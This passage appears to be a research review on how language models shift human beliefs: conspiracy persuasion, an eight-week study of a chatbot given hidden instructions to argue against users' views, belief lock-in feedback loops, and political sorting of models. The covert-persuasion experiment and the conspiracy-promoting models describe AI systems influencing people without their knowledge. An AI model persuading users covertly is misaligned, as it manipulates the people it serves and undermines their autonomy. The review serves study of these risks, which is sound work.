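A model can change people's beliefs even when its claims are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories, and the models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for the theories.

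In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them ended the study with one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

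| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of just 0.068 standard deviations among people the argument reached. Participants who gave the chatbot more openings were also no more persuaded than others. Its remarks were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly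 more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These shifts give a rough idea of attention weights. If participants began three points away from the position the chatbot argued for, the open conversation moved them 16% of the way towards it, and eight weeks of covert argument moved them less than 2%. A model that replaced half of its position over the same eight weeks would have about 25% of the influence at the higher figure and 3% at the lower. People therefore seem to give a model much more weight on questions they discuss with it at length than on those it mentions in passing.

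Both figures could be misleading. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, and it might fade. In a separate test, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents partly cancelled out across the group. A model that leaned the same way with everyone would shift the average. On the other hand, the researchers chose a subject on which they expected views to be easy to change. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in the real world.

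### Feedback and lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop between people and models can fix a belief permanently. In their theory, people keep gathering evidence about an unknown quantity and combine it with the model's estimate, giving more weight to estimates that seem more certain. The model combines people's estimates in the same way. As in persuasion bias, both sides count the same evidence repeatedly, so they become too confident.

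Suppose that n people multiply the model's apparent certainty by λ₂ when they use its estimate, and the model multiplies theirs by λ₁. One trip around the loop then multiplies certainty by

nλ₁λ₂

If this is above 1, confidence reinforces itself, new evidence has less and less effect, and the group settles on a false estimate. With 100 people, both factors need only be slightly above 0.1. For values, the equivalent would be that later changes of mind hardly counted.

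The threshold is easy to pass because the total trust the model places in its users grows with their number. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the model had a fixed amount of trust to divide among its users, as it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, adding users would not take the loop past the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which summarised their beliefs and sent the summary back. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. In one case, their average moved from near the middle to about 0.9. Averaging alone would have left them near the middle, so the leanings they shared from running the same model may have moved them more than the feedback did, as in Yazici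 and colleagues' experiment.

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. In a separate analysis of the most active users, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because other changes at about the same time could have caused the downturns. The feedback loop would also require models to entrench what people already think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could lower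 people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not raise it.

### Preferences that follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe a form of lock-in that can occur even when there is no true answer. In each round, people choose among a model's responses, the next model trains on their choices, and people's preferences move towards what the model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on these choices, a response with a large enough early advantage displaces all the others.

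The model's initial tendency towards one type of response can even outweigh users' preference for another. Suppose that 60% of a model's responses are of type X and 40% are of type Y, while users slightly prefer Y, by 0.05 on the reward scale. Each round, users choose from many responses, and their preferences move halfway towards the model's current mix. With a sharpness of choice of 1, users prefer X after one round, and the model eventually produces only X.

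Adding enough outside data in every round prevents this, and the system then reaches the same end state wherever it starts. If half of the training data in the example were a fixed, even mix of X and Y, the model would return to an even mix. Whoever chooses the outside data strongly influences the outcome, much as the owner of a frozen model does.

Slow updating can itself cause lock-in when people have good reason to change their values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person an assistant that gradually learns their values and also pulls them back towards what it has learned. Suppose that circumstances change steadily and people adapt to them. Leaving aside random changes and the influence of other people, their equations imply that the assistant multiplies the distance by which people lag behind by

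1 + pull ÷ learning rate

With a pull of 0.2, the lag is 1.4 times as long if the assistant learns at a rate of 0.5, and three times as long at a rate of 0.1. Acemoglu and colleagues favour slow updating because, in their model, starting views are unbiased evidence about something that never changes. A slow assistant gives the past the same extra weight even when people's values have changed. Tomašev and colleagues' results come from equations and simulations, which assume that each situation has a set of values that suits it best.

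### Models that attract different people

Users can also choose which model they teach. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences attract more like-minded users. The paper cites an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude.

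To test the training step, the researchers tuned fifteen pairs of models on simulated feedback. Each pair began as two copies of the same model, but one copy's users were 90% Democrats and the other's were 90% Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In every pair, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

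Pooling the feedback largely stopped the split. Two copies of a smaller model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own users, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition of that test only once. They point out that pooling leaves open whose preferences should define the common target. They also haven't shown that users would notice the differences that training produced, or choose a model because of them.
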